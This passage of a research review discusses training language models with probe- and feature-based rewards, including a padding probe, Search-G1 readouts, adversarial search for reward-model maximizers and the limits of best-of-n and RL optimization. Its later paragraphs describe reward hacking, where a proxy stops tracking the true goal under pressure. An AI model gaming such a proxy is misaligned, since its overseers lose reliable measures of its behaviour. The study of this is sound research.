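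Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a probe to discourage padding, meaning reasoning that a model writes after it has already settled on the right answer. To find out when that happened, they interrupted the model at each step and made it answer immediately. A probe on a frozen copy of the model learned to recognize the steps after that point. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned nothing if its average padding score was above a cutoff. These are the results against ordinary reinforcement learning:

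| Task | Padding, according to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.6% → 0% | 77.8% → 83.0% |
| Coding | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% |
| Using tools | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% |
| General knowledge | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% |

A probe's scores are a poor measure of success once they have been used in training, so Parekh and Goyal also had GPT-4.1 assess 100 coding answers from each model without seeing those scores. The share it rated free of padding rose from 49% to 73%. Penalizing length alone made the coding answers shorter but increased padding to 37.4%, so the probe was apparently measuring something more specific than length. The drop in coding accuracy was four problems out of 131, and each result comes from a single training run, so the drop may be due to chance.

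In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained question-answering models that can search Wikipedia. One readout estimated whether the model could have answered without searching, and another estimated whether its answer depended on what it had found. Together, the readouts determined how much extra reward a correct answer received, but a wrong answer could never receive more reward than a correct one.

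A 3-billion-parameter model answered 45.3% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for a method that mainly rewarded correctness. The model also searched less often. When a key fact in the evidence was replaced with a false one, it kept its old answer 3.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the other method. Human judges found that the evidence supported 84% of the correct answers it gave after searching.

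These readouts needed regular refitting, because what a model knows, and so what it needs to look up, changes as it learns. On a second set of questions, Cheng and colleagues measured how often a readout ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 50%. By step 150, unchanged readouts scored between 48% and 61%, while refitted ones scored between 79% and 89%. Yet for the smaller model, training without refitting cut final accuracy only from 36.8% to 35.7%, probably because the reward for correct answers was more reliable and had more influence on training than the readout did.

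Features can also shape a reward without the model being trained to maximize them. *SAEPO* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to work out which tokens in an answer deserve credit for its reward. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tries to remove an unwanted concept's influence from a reward. It measures how much steering towards the concept changes an answer's log-probability, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the reward.

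### How far does ordinary training go?

A test by Kwa and colleagues helps connect searches over inputs with searches over behaviour. They used a faster relative of GCG, the prompt search method, to look for 133-token texts that the larger reward model would score highly. A chat model would write the highest-scoring text they found about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. Training the model to produce it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Picking the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers would require the same KL divergence.

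Best-of-n sampling is more like picking the top photographs from a collection than gradient ascent on pixels. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 60,000 answers is about 4.3 standard deviations above average, well below the 9.5 that v reached at the strange maximizer in the two-coordinate example.

Reinforcement learning can go further, because a thousand small changes that each raise the score a little may make likely an answer that the starting model would never write. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Nobody has shown that this leads to the text equivalent of static, but the fact that such text is improbable under the starting model doesn't rule it out.

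The probe experiments put fairly little optimization pressure on their readouts. Parekh and Goyal's filter gave no extra reward for going further below the cutoff. Cheng and colleagues used their readouts only to adjust the reward for correct answers. In *Features as Rewards*, the ratings for legibility and relevance worked like a prior, and the strongest selection tried, choosing the best of 256 corrections, adds only about 4.5 nats of KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues similarly got their clear images with a strong prior and a cap on the activation.

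But training can do harm without reaching such extremes. The answers in the best-of-n experiments all came from an ordinary language model, and the gold reward still fell when the proxy was used to choose among enough of them. In *Features as Rewards*, the share of false claims that Gemma successfully corrected was still rising when training stopped at step 360, but it may also start to fall with more training against the probes.
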